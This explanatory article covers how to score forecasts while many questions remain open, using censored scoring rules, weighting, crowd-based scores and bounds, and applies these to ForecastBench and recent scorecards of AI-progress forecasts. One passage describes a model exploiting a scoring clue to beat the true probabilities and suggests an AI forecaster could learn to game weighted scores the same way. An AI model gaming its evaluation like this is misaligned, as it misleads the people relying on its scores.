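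Forecasts that depend on the same trend fail together when its pace surprises forecasters, but not necessarily when they see it coming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes one such surprise, in which language models did better than forecasters expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Errors can also differ by type of question. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias across 69 settled questions, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications, which an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed.

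Suppose there are 41 questions and the correct forecast for each is 43%, so the forecaster expects 17.6 events. Suppose also that AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which in advance. Fast progress raises the chance of every event by 10 percentage points, to 53%, and slow progress lowers it to 33%. The forecast of 43% is still correct, but the plausible range of counts is much wider because the events are correlated. The table includes this case and one with a stronger shared effect of 20 points.

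| Shared effect of AI progress | Standard deviation of the count | Chance of 11 or fewer events |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| 10 points up or down | 5.1 | 13% |
| 20 points up or down | 8.7 | 39% |

With the 10-point effect, the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.04, too small to notice by comparing two questions, but across 41 questions it is enough to make a suspicious result unremarkable. More questions about the same period would not help much. Increasing the number of questions from 41 to 410 reduces the standard deviation of the share of events that happen from 8 percentage points to 2 if the outcomes are independent, but only from 13 to 10 with the 10-point effect. The evaluator needs results from other periods, when the pace of progress may have been different.

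Metaculus staff also assumed that outcomes were independent in their 2023 analysis of 64 yes-or-no AI questions. They simulated the outcomes and found that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than the community's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulated scores would vary more if the same surprise could affect several questions. The staff added that too few questions had settled since Dillon's study for them to tell whether his conclusions had changed.

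Banks have the same difficulty when they check forecasts of loan defaults, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considers a bank that expects 1% of its 1,000 loans to default within a year. If defaults were independent, 15 or more defaults would be suspicious at the usual 5% level. In his model, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on a factor all borrowers share and partly on the borrower's own luck. When the correlation between borrowers is 0.05, which Tasche thought appropriate for Germany, the threshold rises to 24 or 25, depending on the approximation. At 0.2 it is 39 or 42. The higher threshold prevents false alarms, but it also makes bad forecasts harder to detect. A bank whose loans default at twice the forecast rate would still have fewer than 24 defaults in most years.

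Another approach is to give related questions less weight. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions together count as 1.5 independent ones, and 15 count as 3.75. Metaculus concedes that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgement. The formula suits small groups, such as questions about whether one quantity will pass several thresholds. It is less useful for a list in which every question depends on the pace of AI progress. For such a list, it is better to calculate the range for fast and slow progress, as above.

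When outcomes are correlated, a forecaster can also benefit from gambling. With the 20-point effect, the count will probably be near 26 or near 9, and rarely near the expected 17.6. A forecaster who says 63% every time therefore has an even chance of looking well calibrated, while one who correctly says 43% will probably look wrong either way. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar strategy for AI forecasters, in which a model guesses the winner of a US presidential election and bases all its political forecasts on that guess.

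### When there is only one probability

Many forecasts give only a single probability for a distant date. To work out how many events the forecaster expected by the cut-off, the evaluator has to assume how the risk is spread over time. For the 30-year earthquake forecasts, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk. *Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, also uses a constant hazard by default because this assumes the least about timing.

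The post gives examples in which a constant hazard would be wrong. Politicians tend to settle a dispute over the US debt ceiling at the last moment, so the hazard rises sharply. In the post's illustration, the first eleven months of the year have 10% of the probability of a deal and the final day has 55%. A ceasefire is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks, so its hazard decreases over time. The hazard for an AI milestone may rise if a system has to improve a great deal before it can pass the threshold.

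When the timing is unclear, the evaluator can try all three. If P is the stated probability and s is the share of the forecast period that has passed, a convenient formula is

probability by now = 1 − (1 − P)^(s^k)

where k is 1 for a constant hazard, more than 1 for a rising one and less than 1 for a falling one. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave each of 50 events a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2035. At a cut-off at the end of 2027, s is 0.2.

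| Assumed hazard | Chance per event by the end of 2027 | Expected events out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (k = 2) | 2% | 1.0 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 10% | 4.9 |
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 20% | 10.2 |

If five events have happened, the forecasts look right under a constant hazard, much too low under a rising one, and too high under a falling one. The evaluator should report all three results and conclude that the record can't yet show whether the forecasts were accurate. If there is a good reason to prefer one assumption for a type of question, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the outcomes, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that makes the forecaster look best.

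A record with no events is especially hard to interpret. If the 50 events are independent, the chance that none has happened by the end of 2027 is 0.6% under a constant hazard but 36% under a rising one. A forecaster who expected AI milestones to arrive late in the period could therefore reasonably say that two years without any are only weak evidence against the forecast.

A very high count is easier to judge. The forecaster expected 20 events over the whole ten years, so the expected number by the end of 2027 cannot exceed 20, whatever we assume about timing. If 30 have already happened, the forecasts were too low, although a single surprise about the pace of AI progress could account for much of the error.

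## Scoring forecasts while questions are still open

Comparing the number of events with the number a forecaster expected can show that the forecaster's probabilities were too high or too low overall, but it often can't show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose four of ten questions become events. One forecaster gave every question 40%. Another gave 80% to five questions, including the four that became events, and 0% to the rest. Both expected four events, so both pass the comparison, although the second knew much more. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a score for each question, including the open ones.

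The score should also reward honesty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper when all the outcomes are known. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

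If a forecaster gives probability q to an event whose true probability is p, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), so the best forecast is q = p. This is no longer true when only the settled questions are scored. If only "yes" can arrive early, the early score depends on (1 − q)² alone, and the forecaster gets the best early score by answering 100% to every question.

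### Scoring the forecast for the cut-off date

When a question asks whether an event will happen within three years, it may still be open after one year, but the evaluator can already check whether the event happened in the first year. If the forecaster supplied a forecast curve, which gives the probability that the event happens by each date, the evaluator can score the probability for the data cut-off instead of the one for the full three years.

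Take ten three-year questions, one of which has ended in an event by the end of year one. Forecasters A and B gave the same probabilities to all ten:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by the end of year 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Probability by the end of year 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Brier score, settled question only (three-year forecast) | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, all ten questions (one-year forecast) | 0.09 | 0.13 |

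B is far ahead on the settled question, because B gave the higher probability and the answer was "yes". Over all ten questions A is ahead, scoring (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09 to B's (0.7² + 9 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.13, where lower is better. B expected three events in the first year, and there was one. But ten questions are too few to show who forecasts better, since a second event in year one would have given both forecasters 0.17.

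Questions usually open on different dates, so at any cut-off some are older than others. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, deal with the same problem in data about customers who joined a service at different times. Their solution is to choose an age t and score only the cases that the evaluator could have watched for at least that long:

score at age t = average of (1 if the event happened by age t, otherwise 0, minus the forecast for age t)²

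This method is the scheduled-date filter with the chosen age in place of the deadline. Suppose 50 questions opened two years ago and another 50 opened one year ago. Each event has a 20% chance of happening in its first year and a 20% chance of happening in its second, so the correct two-year forecast is 40%. Ten events happen in the first year of each batch, and ten more happen in the second year of the older batch. The score at age two uses only the older batch, which has 20 events and 30 non-events, so a forecast of 40% gets the correct score of 0.24. If something rules out an event early, its question counts as a non-event at every later age.

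The method needs probabilities for dates before the deadline. If the forecaster gave only a three-year figure, the evaluator again has to assume a hazard, and that choice can change the ranking. The method also can't test forecasts for dates after the cut-off, so B's 60% for year three may still turn out to be right. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that if two forecasts agree up to the last date anyone has observed, no score based on the observed data can separate them. A five-year probability is therefore still an extrapolation after two years of follow-up.

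### The censored log score

Cut-off scoring treats an event in January and an event in December alike. A forecaster who said that an AI system would pass some threshold early in the year, and was right, gets no credit for the timing. The censored log score gives that credit. For each question, the penalty is

- event happened at time y: −log f(y)
- event has not happened by the cut-off c: −log(1 − F(c))

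where F is the forecast curve and f is its slope, which measures how much probability the forecaster placed around that moment. An open question therefore counts as evidence for anyone who thought the event would take longer.

If we treat the first year as a single period, f(y) becomes the probability of an event in that year. With natural logarithms, A's penalty is 2.30 for the event and 0.11 for each open question, an average of 0.33. B's penalties are 1.20 and 0.36, an average of 0.44, so A is ahead again.

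The size of the score means little by itself. If both forecasters had spread their first-year probability evenly over twelve months, and the evaluator scored the month of the event, each average would rise by 0.25 and the gap would stay the same. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, therefore advise evaluators to use the same time grid for everyone and to look at rankings rather than absolute values.

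The log score's penalty is infinite if an event happens at a time when the forecaster gave it no chance, which a forecaster can do by accident. A person who gives probabilities for only three dates hasn't said how the probability is spread between them, and a computer model may produce a curve that rises in steps, with zero probability between the steps. Someone then has to smooth the curve, and the score depends partly on how they do it. A platform that wants to use the log score should therefore ask for probabilities over fixed periods from the start. According to Zobolas and colleagues, one earlier study recommended at least 16 to 32 periods.

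### The ranked probability score, cut at the cut-off

The continuous ranked probability score avoids infinite penalties. It takes the squared error at every moment and adds the errors up over time. With a data cut-off c, the sum stops at c:

score = ∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

Here H(s) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. For an open question H stays at 0 throughout.

Suppose A's and B's curves rise in a straight line during year one and the single event came halfway through the year. Measured in years, A's penalty is 0.428 for the event and 0.003 for each open question, an average of 0.046. B's penalty is 0.305 for the event and 0.030 for each open question, an average of 0.058. B's average is higher because its penalty is nine times as large as A's on each of the nine questions where nothing happened, which outweighs its smaller penalty for the event.

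The sum must stop at the cut-off for every question. An earlier version, the Survival-CRPS, stops there for open cases but continues past it for cases where the event has happened, since H is then known to stay at 1. This can reverse a ranking. If the sum for the one settled question continues to the end of year three, with both curves again rising in straight lines, A's average becomes 0.175 and B's becomes 0.120, which reverses their order. The extra two years add penalties for giving the settled event too low a probability, but none for giving the nine open ones too high a probability. Zobolas and colleagues constructed examples in which a wrong forecast gets a better expected Survival-CRPS than the true one. In Jonkers and colleagues' simulations, where the true probabilities were known, the version that stops at the cut-off for both kinds of case ranked the true forecast first in all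 four settings, as did their versions of the log and Brier scores.

Older questions count more in this score because they have more time to build up error. A question watched for three years can add at most 3 to the total, and one watched for a month at most 1/12. To correct for this, the evaluator can divide each question's score by the time from its opening to the cut-off. Dividing by the time to the event instead would make the weights depend on the outcome again.

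### Weighting the outcomes that are known

Cut-off scoring requires the evaluator to know how long each question would have been observed if it had not resolved. This is easy to know when all the questions share one data cut-off. It is impossible in many medical studies, because patients move away or stop attending, and nobody knows when a patient who died would otherwise have left the study.

In 1999 Erika Graf and colleagues proposed a weighted Brier score for such data. Let G(u) be the probability that a case is still under observation at age u. At a chosen age t, each case contributes

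- event seen at age y, no later than t: (1 − F(t))² / G(y)
- still under observation at age t, with no event: F(t)² / G(t)
- lost from view before age t, with no event: 0

and the evaluator divides the sum by the number of all cases. The method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting. A case observed for a long time stands in for similar cases that disappeared. In the two batches of 50 questions, every question was under observation for one year but only half for two, so G is 1 during the first year and 0.5 during the second. For a forecast of 40% at age two, the calculation is:

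| Group | Questions | Weight | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event in first year | 20 | 1 | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| Event in second year | 10 | 2 | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| No event after two years | 30 | 2 | 0.16 | 9.6 |
| Open at age one | 40 | 0 | – | 0 |
| All | 100 | | | 24.0 |

The average is 0.24, which is correct, and the weights add up to 100. Without weights, the 60 known outcomes would give 0.26.

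Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the weights are right only if the length of observation is unrelated to the outcome. For example, a set of 100 questions, all two years old, might have 20 events in each year and 60 that never happen. After the first year, moderators stop tracking 20 of the 80 open questions because the events seem very unlikely, and none of them happens. Because 60 of the 80 remain, the evaluator gives every second-year outcome a weight of 80/60. This raises the weighted share of "yes" outcomes from the true 40% to 47%. A forecaster who correctly said 40% then scores worse (0.253) than one who said 47% (0.249). Jonkers and colleagues point out that evaluators generally can't detect this kind of distortion from the recorded data.

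The formula also fails when no question is old enough. On a platform that opened two years ago, G(5) is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. If one question in a hundred is five years old, its outcome has a weight of 100 and may determine the ranking. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights, which makes the score more stable but introduces some bias.

Weighted scoring also has a subtler failure that matters more for forecasting, because someone who knows when a question opened knows how long the evaluator can have watched it. Suppose a rival says 40% for the older batch but 100% for the younger one. The ten early events in the younger batch then add nothing to the rival's score, and its 40 open questions have no weight. The rival's weighted score is 0.204, which beats the honest forecaster's 0.24 (lower is better), even though a forecast of 100% is absurd. Cut-off scoring at age two gives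 both of them 0.24, because it ignores the younger batch.

A model can develop this fault through ordinary training. Kvamme and Borgan studied customers of the music service KKBox, whom they could follow only until 29 January 2017. One model treated customers who were still subscribed on that date as censored cases. Another dropped customers whose outcome at a given age was unknown, so it tended to overestimate how many would leave. At longer ages, the second model did better on the usual weighted score, but the first did better on Kvamme and Borgan's cut-off score, computed on a test set of 100,000 customers. In a simulation, they gave a model a clue to each case's last date of observation. The model learned the true curve up to that date, predicted that the event was certain after it, and got a better weighted score than the true probabilities did. An AI forecaster trained on settled questions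 could learn to do the same by using each question's opening date as the clue.

Weights are an unnecessary risk if the evaluator knows when observation ends for every question. Jonkers and colleagues note that when the end of observation is fixed by design, the evaluator can score each case directly up to that point, and the condition about unrelated observation times holds automatically. Weights remain useful when questions dropped out at unpredictable times and nobody recorded when the settled questions would have dropped out.

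### Which scores reward honesty

The Brier score at the cut-off, the ranked probability score cut at the same point, and the censored log score are all proper for the part of the forecast curve that the evaluator can observe. The censored log score has the most proofs behind it. Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proved that one version is strictly proper, and Zobolas and colleagues proved the same under a different definition. In their simulations, the log score also separated accurate models from inaccurate ones well, while the weighted Brier score at a single late date did so poorly. They recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for any of these scores.

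Zobolas and colleagues also argue that the weighted Brier score and the log score can both stop being proper when some cases never have an event. Kvamme and Borgan's derivation for the Brier score avoids this problem because it counts any case still free of the event at age t. The formula that Zobolas and colleagues use gives no score to a case that reaches neither an event nor an end of observation. In a forecasting record, every open question reaches the data cut-off and the evaluator can count it there, so the warning should not apply.

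Another shortcut, filling in the missing answers from the forecaster's own probabilities, rewards extreme forecasts. If a forecaster says 30% for an open question, the evaluator might enter the Brier score that the forecaster should expect, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0% or 100% would then receive a perfect score on every open question. Some of the scores in Yanagisawa's paper have a similar problem because their weights depend on the true distribution of event times. When Jonkers and colleagues used the forecast in place of that distribution, the true forecast often scored worse than its rivals. In a setting with four rival forecasts designed to exploit this weakness, two versions of the Brier score and the ranked probability score all ranked the true forecast last. An evaluator can fairly use a forecaster's own curve to calculate how many events they expected, but not to fill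 in the outcomes of open questions.

### Using the crowd's current probability

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, publish a running crowd probability for each open question. ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI models new forecasting questions every two weeks, takes some of its questions from these sites. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its original design in *ForecastBench*. It scored a model's forecast on an open market question by the squared difference between that forecast and the crowd's probability on the previous day. Once the question settled, the actual outcome replaced the crowd's probability. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the settlement date approaches.

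Scoring open questions against the crowd's current forecast counteracts selection by speed. In the earlier example, one forecaster correctly gave 20% to each of 100 five-year events, and a rival gave 90%. After two years the rival was far ahead, because only the eight settled questions counted. Twelve of the other 92 events are still to come, so a well-informed crowd would now give each of the 92 a 13% chance. If that figure is used as the answer for the open questions, the forecaster scores 0.056 and the rival 0.55. Lower is better, so the forecaster is correctly ranked first.

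But 0.056 is much better than the forecaster's final score of 0.16. If the crowd's probability m is correct, a forecast of q has an expected final Brier score of (q − m)² + m(1 − m), and the rule leaves out m(1 − m), the part that comes from chance. A forecast of 50% on a question that the crowd also puts at 50% scores 0 while the question is open and 0.25 once it resolves. A record can therefore look better just because more of its questions are open. Adding m(1 − m) for each open question fixes this. The two forecasters then score 0.16 and 0.65, the same as their final scores.

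If the crowd is wrong, no such repair is available. Suppose the crowd says 30% and the true probability is 10%. While the question is open, a forecaster who says 10% scores 0.04 and one who copies the crowd scores 0, where lower is better. Once the question has settled, their expected scores are 0.09 and 0.13, so the better forecaster was behind while it was open. The best strategy under the crowd rule is to predict what the crowd will say on the day of scoring. This matches giving an honest probability only if the crowd's later probabilities will be right on average. If a crowd underestimates AI progress for three years, anyone who sees the mistake and forecasts accordingly gets a worse score on every open question during that time.

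The rule also made copying very attractive, since many of the models were given the crowd's figure. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market figures in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench also originally filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd's probability, so a model could receive the crowd's figure without copying it. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some would call this too generous, but they did not want to favour entrants who took prices from the market websites.

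By October 2025, ForecastBench had changed its scoring to adjust for the difficulty of each question. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it now takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026) worked through the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line*, which implies that only settled market questions now count. A forecaster who copies the due-date price exactly gets an adjusted score of zero, which matches the market but is no longer the best possible score. Of 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than zero, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested.

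Agreeing with the crowd no longer earns a perfect score, but dropping the open questions brings back early-resolution bias. One of ForecastBench's market questions is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which in practice can settle early only as "yes". Suppose the market correctly gives such events a 20% chance and a forecaster says 40%. The forecaster's adjusted score, which is their squared error minus the market's, is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when the event happens and 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 when it does not, where lower is better. The average is 0.04 over all the questions, slightly worse than the market, but −0.28 while only the early events have settled. Subtracting the market's error removes the bias only for forecasters who agree with the market. How much this matters on ForecastBench depends on how many of its settled market questions ended before their deadlines.

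The other half of the benchmark avoids this problem. Its questions are about the value of a statistic, such as a share price, on a fixed date between 7 days and 10 years ahead, so none can settle early. But short forecasts dominate the record, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and competes with the AI systems. A new model joins a preliminary leaderboard after 225 of these questions have settled, typically about ten days after it enters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). By then, only its seven-day forecasts can have come due. The main leaderboard, which includes market questions, adds a model after 50 days.

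ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score), so that higher is better. This index would not be proper if applied to a single question. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. When a reader raised this point, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that the index is not proper but said that the rankings were unaffected. That is true for a leaderboard that averages the scores before converting the average to an index. Converting each question's score before averaging would reward exaggerated forecasts.

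### Bounds that assume nothing

The evaluator can also calculate how far the open questions could change the result, without guessing their answers. The same method gave a range for the SARS death rate, from the rate if all the patients still in hospital recovered to the rate if they all died.

For the three-year forecasts of A and B, one question has settled as "yes" and nine are open. A's final Brier score will be 0.13 if none of the nine events happens and 0.49 if all of them do. B's will be between 0.16 and 0.34. The ranges overlap almost entirely, which suggests that we know nothing about who will win. But the same nine outcomes will decide both scores, so it is better to put bounds on the difference. If k of the nine events happen,

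- A's total is 1.3 + 0.4k
- B's total is 3.4 − 0.2k

and the lines cross at k = 3.5. A will finish ahead if three or fewer of the events happen, and B if four or more do. The evaluator can report this without any assumption about timing or crowds.

It also shows where the forecasters disagree. Given that nine events did not happen in year one, A's curve implies that two of them will happen by year three, and B's implies 3.9. Assuming the events are independent, B has about a 12% chance of finishing ahead if A is right about the remaining risk, and only about a 59% chance even if B is right.

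If two forecasters gave probabilities a and b for an open question, its outcome can move the gap between their total Brier scores by 2 × |a − b|. Questions on which they agree can't affect the ranking. The bounds on the final gap are therefore tight when the forecasters differ on few open questions, and wide when most questions are open and the forecasters are far apart. When the bounds are tight, one forecaster may already have a lead that the other can't overcome. Under the log score the bounds can be too wide to be useful, because a forecaster who gave an event a 0.1% chance takes a very large loss if it happens.

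The choice between these methods depends mostly on what forecasters supplied and on whether the evaluator knows how long each question was under observation:

| Available data | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast curves and a known end of observation for each question | Ranked probability score cut at the cut-off, or censored log score | No test of later dates; the log score needs a smooth curve |
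| Probabilities for a few dates, at least one of them before the cut-off | Brier score at that date, for all questions old enough | Ignores timing within the period |
| Forecast curves, but observation ended at unpredictable and unrecorded times | Brier score with inverse probability of censoring weights | Wrong if dropping out is related to the outcome; impossible beyond the oldest question |
| Only a probability for the final deadline, with an active crowd on each question | Squared gap to the crowd plus m(1 − m), labelled as provisional | Penalises forecasters who are right when the crowd is wrong |
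| Only a probability for the final deadline, with no crowd | Bounds on the difference between forecasters | Often too wide to name a winner |

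## Checking recent scorecards of AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts predict a best-so-far measure, such as the highest score any model has achieved on a benchmark. This figure can rise but not fall, so a forecast for the end of December can prove too low in September, but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. If a model scores 40% in September, a forecast of 30% is already too low, while a forecast of 90% could still be right.

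The early verdict on the 30% forecast is sound, but adding up such verdicts gives a biased total. Suppose a forecaster's median estimates for 100 benchmarks are perfectly calibrated, so 50 scores will finish the year above the estimate and 50 below. If 30 of the 50 that will finish above have already done so by the end of September, an evaluator checking then will find 30 forecasts that were too low and none that were too high, even though the count in January will be 50 of each.

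Early comparisons between cautious and bullish forecasters have the same problem, because only the cautious forecasts can be proven wrong early. Suppose the benchmark that stood at 40% in September finishes the year at 45%. The 30% forecast misses by 15 points and the 90% forecast by 45, but a September scorecard would have listed the first as a miss and the second as "on track". The evaluator can be sure the bullish forecast will be closer only once the best score passes 60%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

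The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In a LEAP survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the question will resolve at 33% or more, although the benchmark's problems change and later models may score lower on new ones. If the question had asked about the score on December's problems, it would still be open. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and 14% is about two, so the difference is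 only about three problems.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

On 24 October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, still ten weeks away.

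Todd covers LEAP forecasts, including his own as a panellist, and a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. He also covers *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The measures include FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, and annualised revenue, a company's current rate of income projected over a full year. They also include the time horizon, from the AI evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time.

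| Forecast | Due | Result Todd reports | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work tasks: 4% (most forecasters) | End of 2025 | 5.7% | Past its date; too low |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue: $38bn (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | About $65bn | Past its date; too low |
| FrontierMath: 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% in September | Decided early; too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 | Decided early; too low |
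| Time horizon: 3 hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Passed in April | Decided early; too low |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue: $90bn (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100bn by July | Almost decided; too low |
| AI solves a major open maths problem: about 2054 (median researcher) | None | Solved in September 2026 | Decided early; too late |
| Time horizon: 6 hours (Todd) | End of 2026 | Above 3 hours | Open |
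| Frontier AI revenue: $225bn (Todd) | End of 2026 | $100bn by July | Open |
| AI-assisted work tasks: 12% (Todd) | 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Open |
| AI solves such a problem: 7% chance (Todd) | December 2027 | Solution awaits validation | Open |
| FrontierMath: 97% (Todd) | 2030 | 94% in September 2026 | Open |

The $90 billion revenue forecast is only "almost decided" because revenue can fall, unlike a best score. Todd's figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported, perhaps because the problem sets differ, but both are higher than his forecast.

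All seven forecasts that were decided or nearly decided underestimated what happened. Five had not yet reached their dates, so an underestimate was the only error that could already show. The other two were past their dates and could have been too high or too low, which makes them better evidence for Todd's conclusion, though two is a small sample. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

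The early cases are still some evidence against the forecasts, because good median forecasts should not all fall behind so quickly. Most panellists gave lower figures than Todd for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. With the three-hour and $90 billion forecasts, that makes four typical forecasts for the end of 2026, and actual results had passed all four by July. A good median has a 50% chance of being too low, so if the four were independent, the chance of all four being too low by December would be 1 in 16. But all four depend on the pace of AI progress, and if they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 1 in 2.

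Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. In its December 2025 survey alone, LEAP asked its panel to forecast junior hiring, data-centre capacity and company valuations per employee for 2026, and none of these appears in the table. A fair count would include every question the panel answered about 2026.

The date of each answer matters too. LEAP asked about METR's time horizons in its eighth survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the results on 2 June. If the three-hour forecast comes from that survey, some panellists may have given it around when a model passed three hours. That would suggest they didn't know what current models could do, which is a different mistake from misjudging the trend.

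Todd's summary of his own record has the same bias as the wider scorecard. He says that three of his forecasts were within his stated ranges and that his two misses were both much too slow. But two of the three successes, on time horizons and revenue, were not due until the end of December. They could still become misses, and a forecast that was too high could not have been counted as a miss in October.

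### Who is ahead on revenue

Todd suggests that his $225 billion revenue forecast may prove too optimistic. The superforecasters' $90 billion was almost certainly too low, but Todd's forecast could still be further off. Assuming both figures cover the same companies, Todd will be closer only if the year-end total is above the midpoint of $157.5 billion. At $150 billion, for example, the superforecasters would be off by $60 billion and Todd by $75 billion.

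Which forecast is closer also depends on the scale. At $150 billion, the superforecasters would be off by a factor of 1.67 and Todd by a factor of 1.5, so Todd would be closer in proportional terms. Proportional error makes more sense for a quantity that multiplies every year, but the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the result.

An evaluator can test both forecasts before the final result by calculating what each implied for July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Assuming constant growth from there, the superforecasters' forecast implied about $57 billion at the end of July and Todd's about $98 billion. The actual figure was $100 billion, so Todd's forecast was roughly on track. This evidence is weaker than a final result because growth may slow and xAI's revenue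 slightly inflates the starting point, but the test could have counted against either forecast.

### Forecasts that are wrong in one sense only

Todd's FrontierMath forecast shows why a level and a date need separate scores. He expected the best score to be 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Because the best score in 2030 must be between 94% and 100%, his forecast of the level can't be wrong by more than three points. An evaluator who scores only the 2030 level would therefore give him nearly full marks, even though he expected the benchmark to take more than three years longer to get there.

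His 7% chance for a major mathematics result by December 2027 may turn out similarly. Todd calls it "woefully off" because AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But the 7% may have been an answer to the panel's Millennium Prize question, which will almost certainly resolve as "no" because the prize's rules are slow. In that case, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.005, close to perfect.

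A different choice of forecasts can reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions and counts only the settled ones. In September, five of its 11 had settled and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code by 2025. Bold claims with short deadlines settle first, so they dominate the early record. Once the other six settle, the success rate could be from 9% to 64%. These failures fit Todd's finding that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but he adds that things they expected in six months often happened within 18 months.

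### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check early than most bullish forecasts because it gives figures for dates along the way. If it predicts progress that is too fast, readers can find that out before 2027. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar check in August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He explains that if progress had been very fast, models might already have been able to complete eight-hour tasks half the time. They couldn't, although the time horizon METR measures was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

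The scenario's authors have graded it several times, using a pace of 100% to mean that events are moving exactly as fast as predicted:

| Date of assessment | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2025 predictions, averaged by category | 58–66% |
| February 2026 | The same predictions, averaged individually | 75% (mean), 84% (median) |
| July 2026 | Preliminary update with more data | About 75% |
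| August 2026 | New evaluation | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Speed-up of AI progress due to AI | 5 months ahead |

The first two rows average the same outcomes in different ways. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) consider the average by category the better indicator and report that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Individual items vary widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. There are two figures for growth in time horizons, 104% and 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error and did not match a central run of the underlying model.

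Small changes in pace move the distant dates a lot. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its main events end 33 months later, at the end of 2027. At 90% of the predicted pace, those events would finish in about April 2028, and at 70%, in about March 2029. Todd takes the 70–90% figure from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

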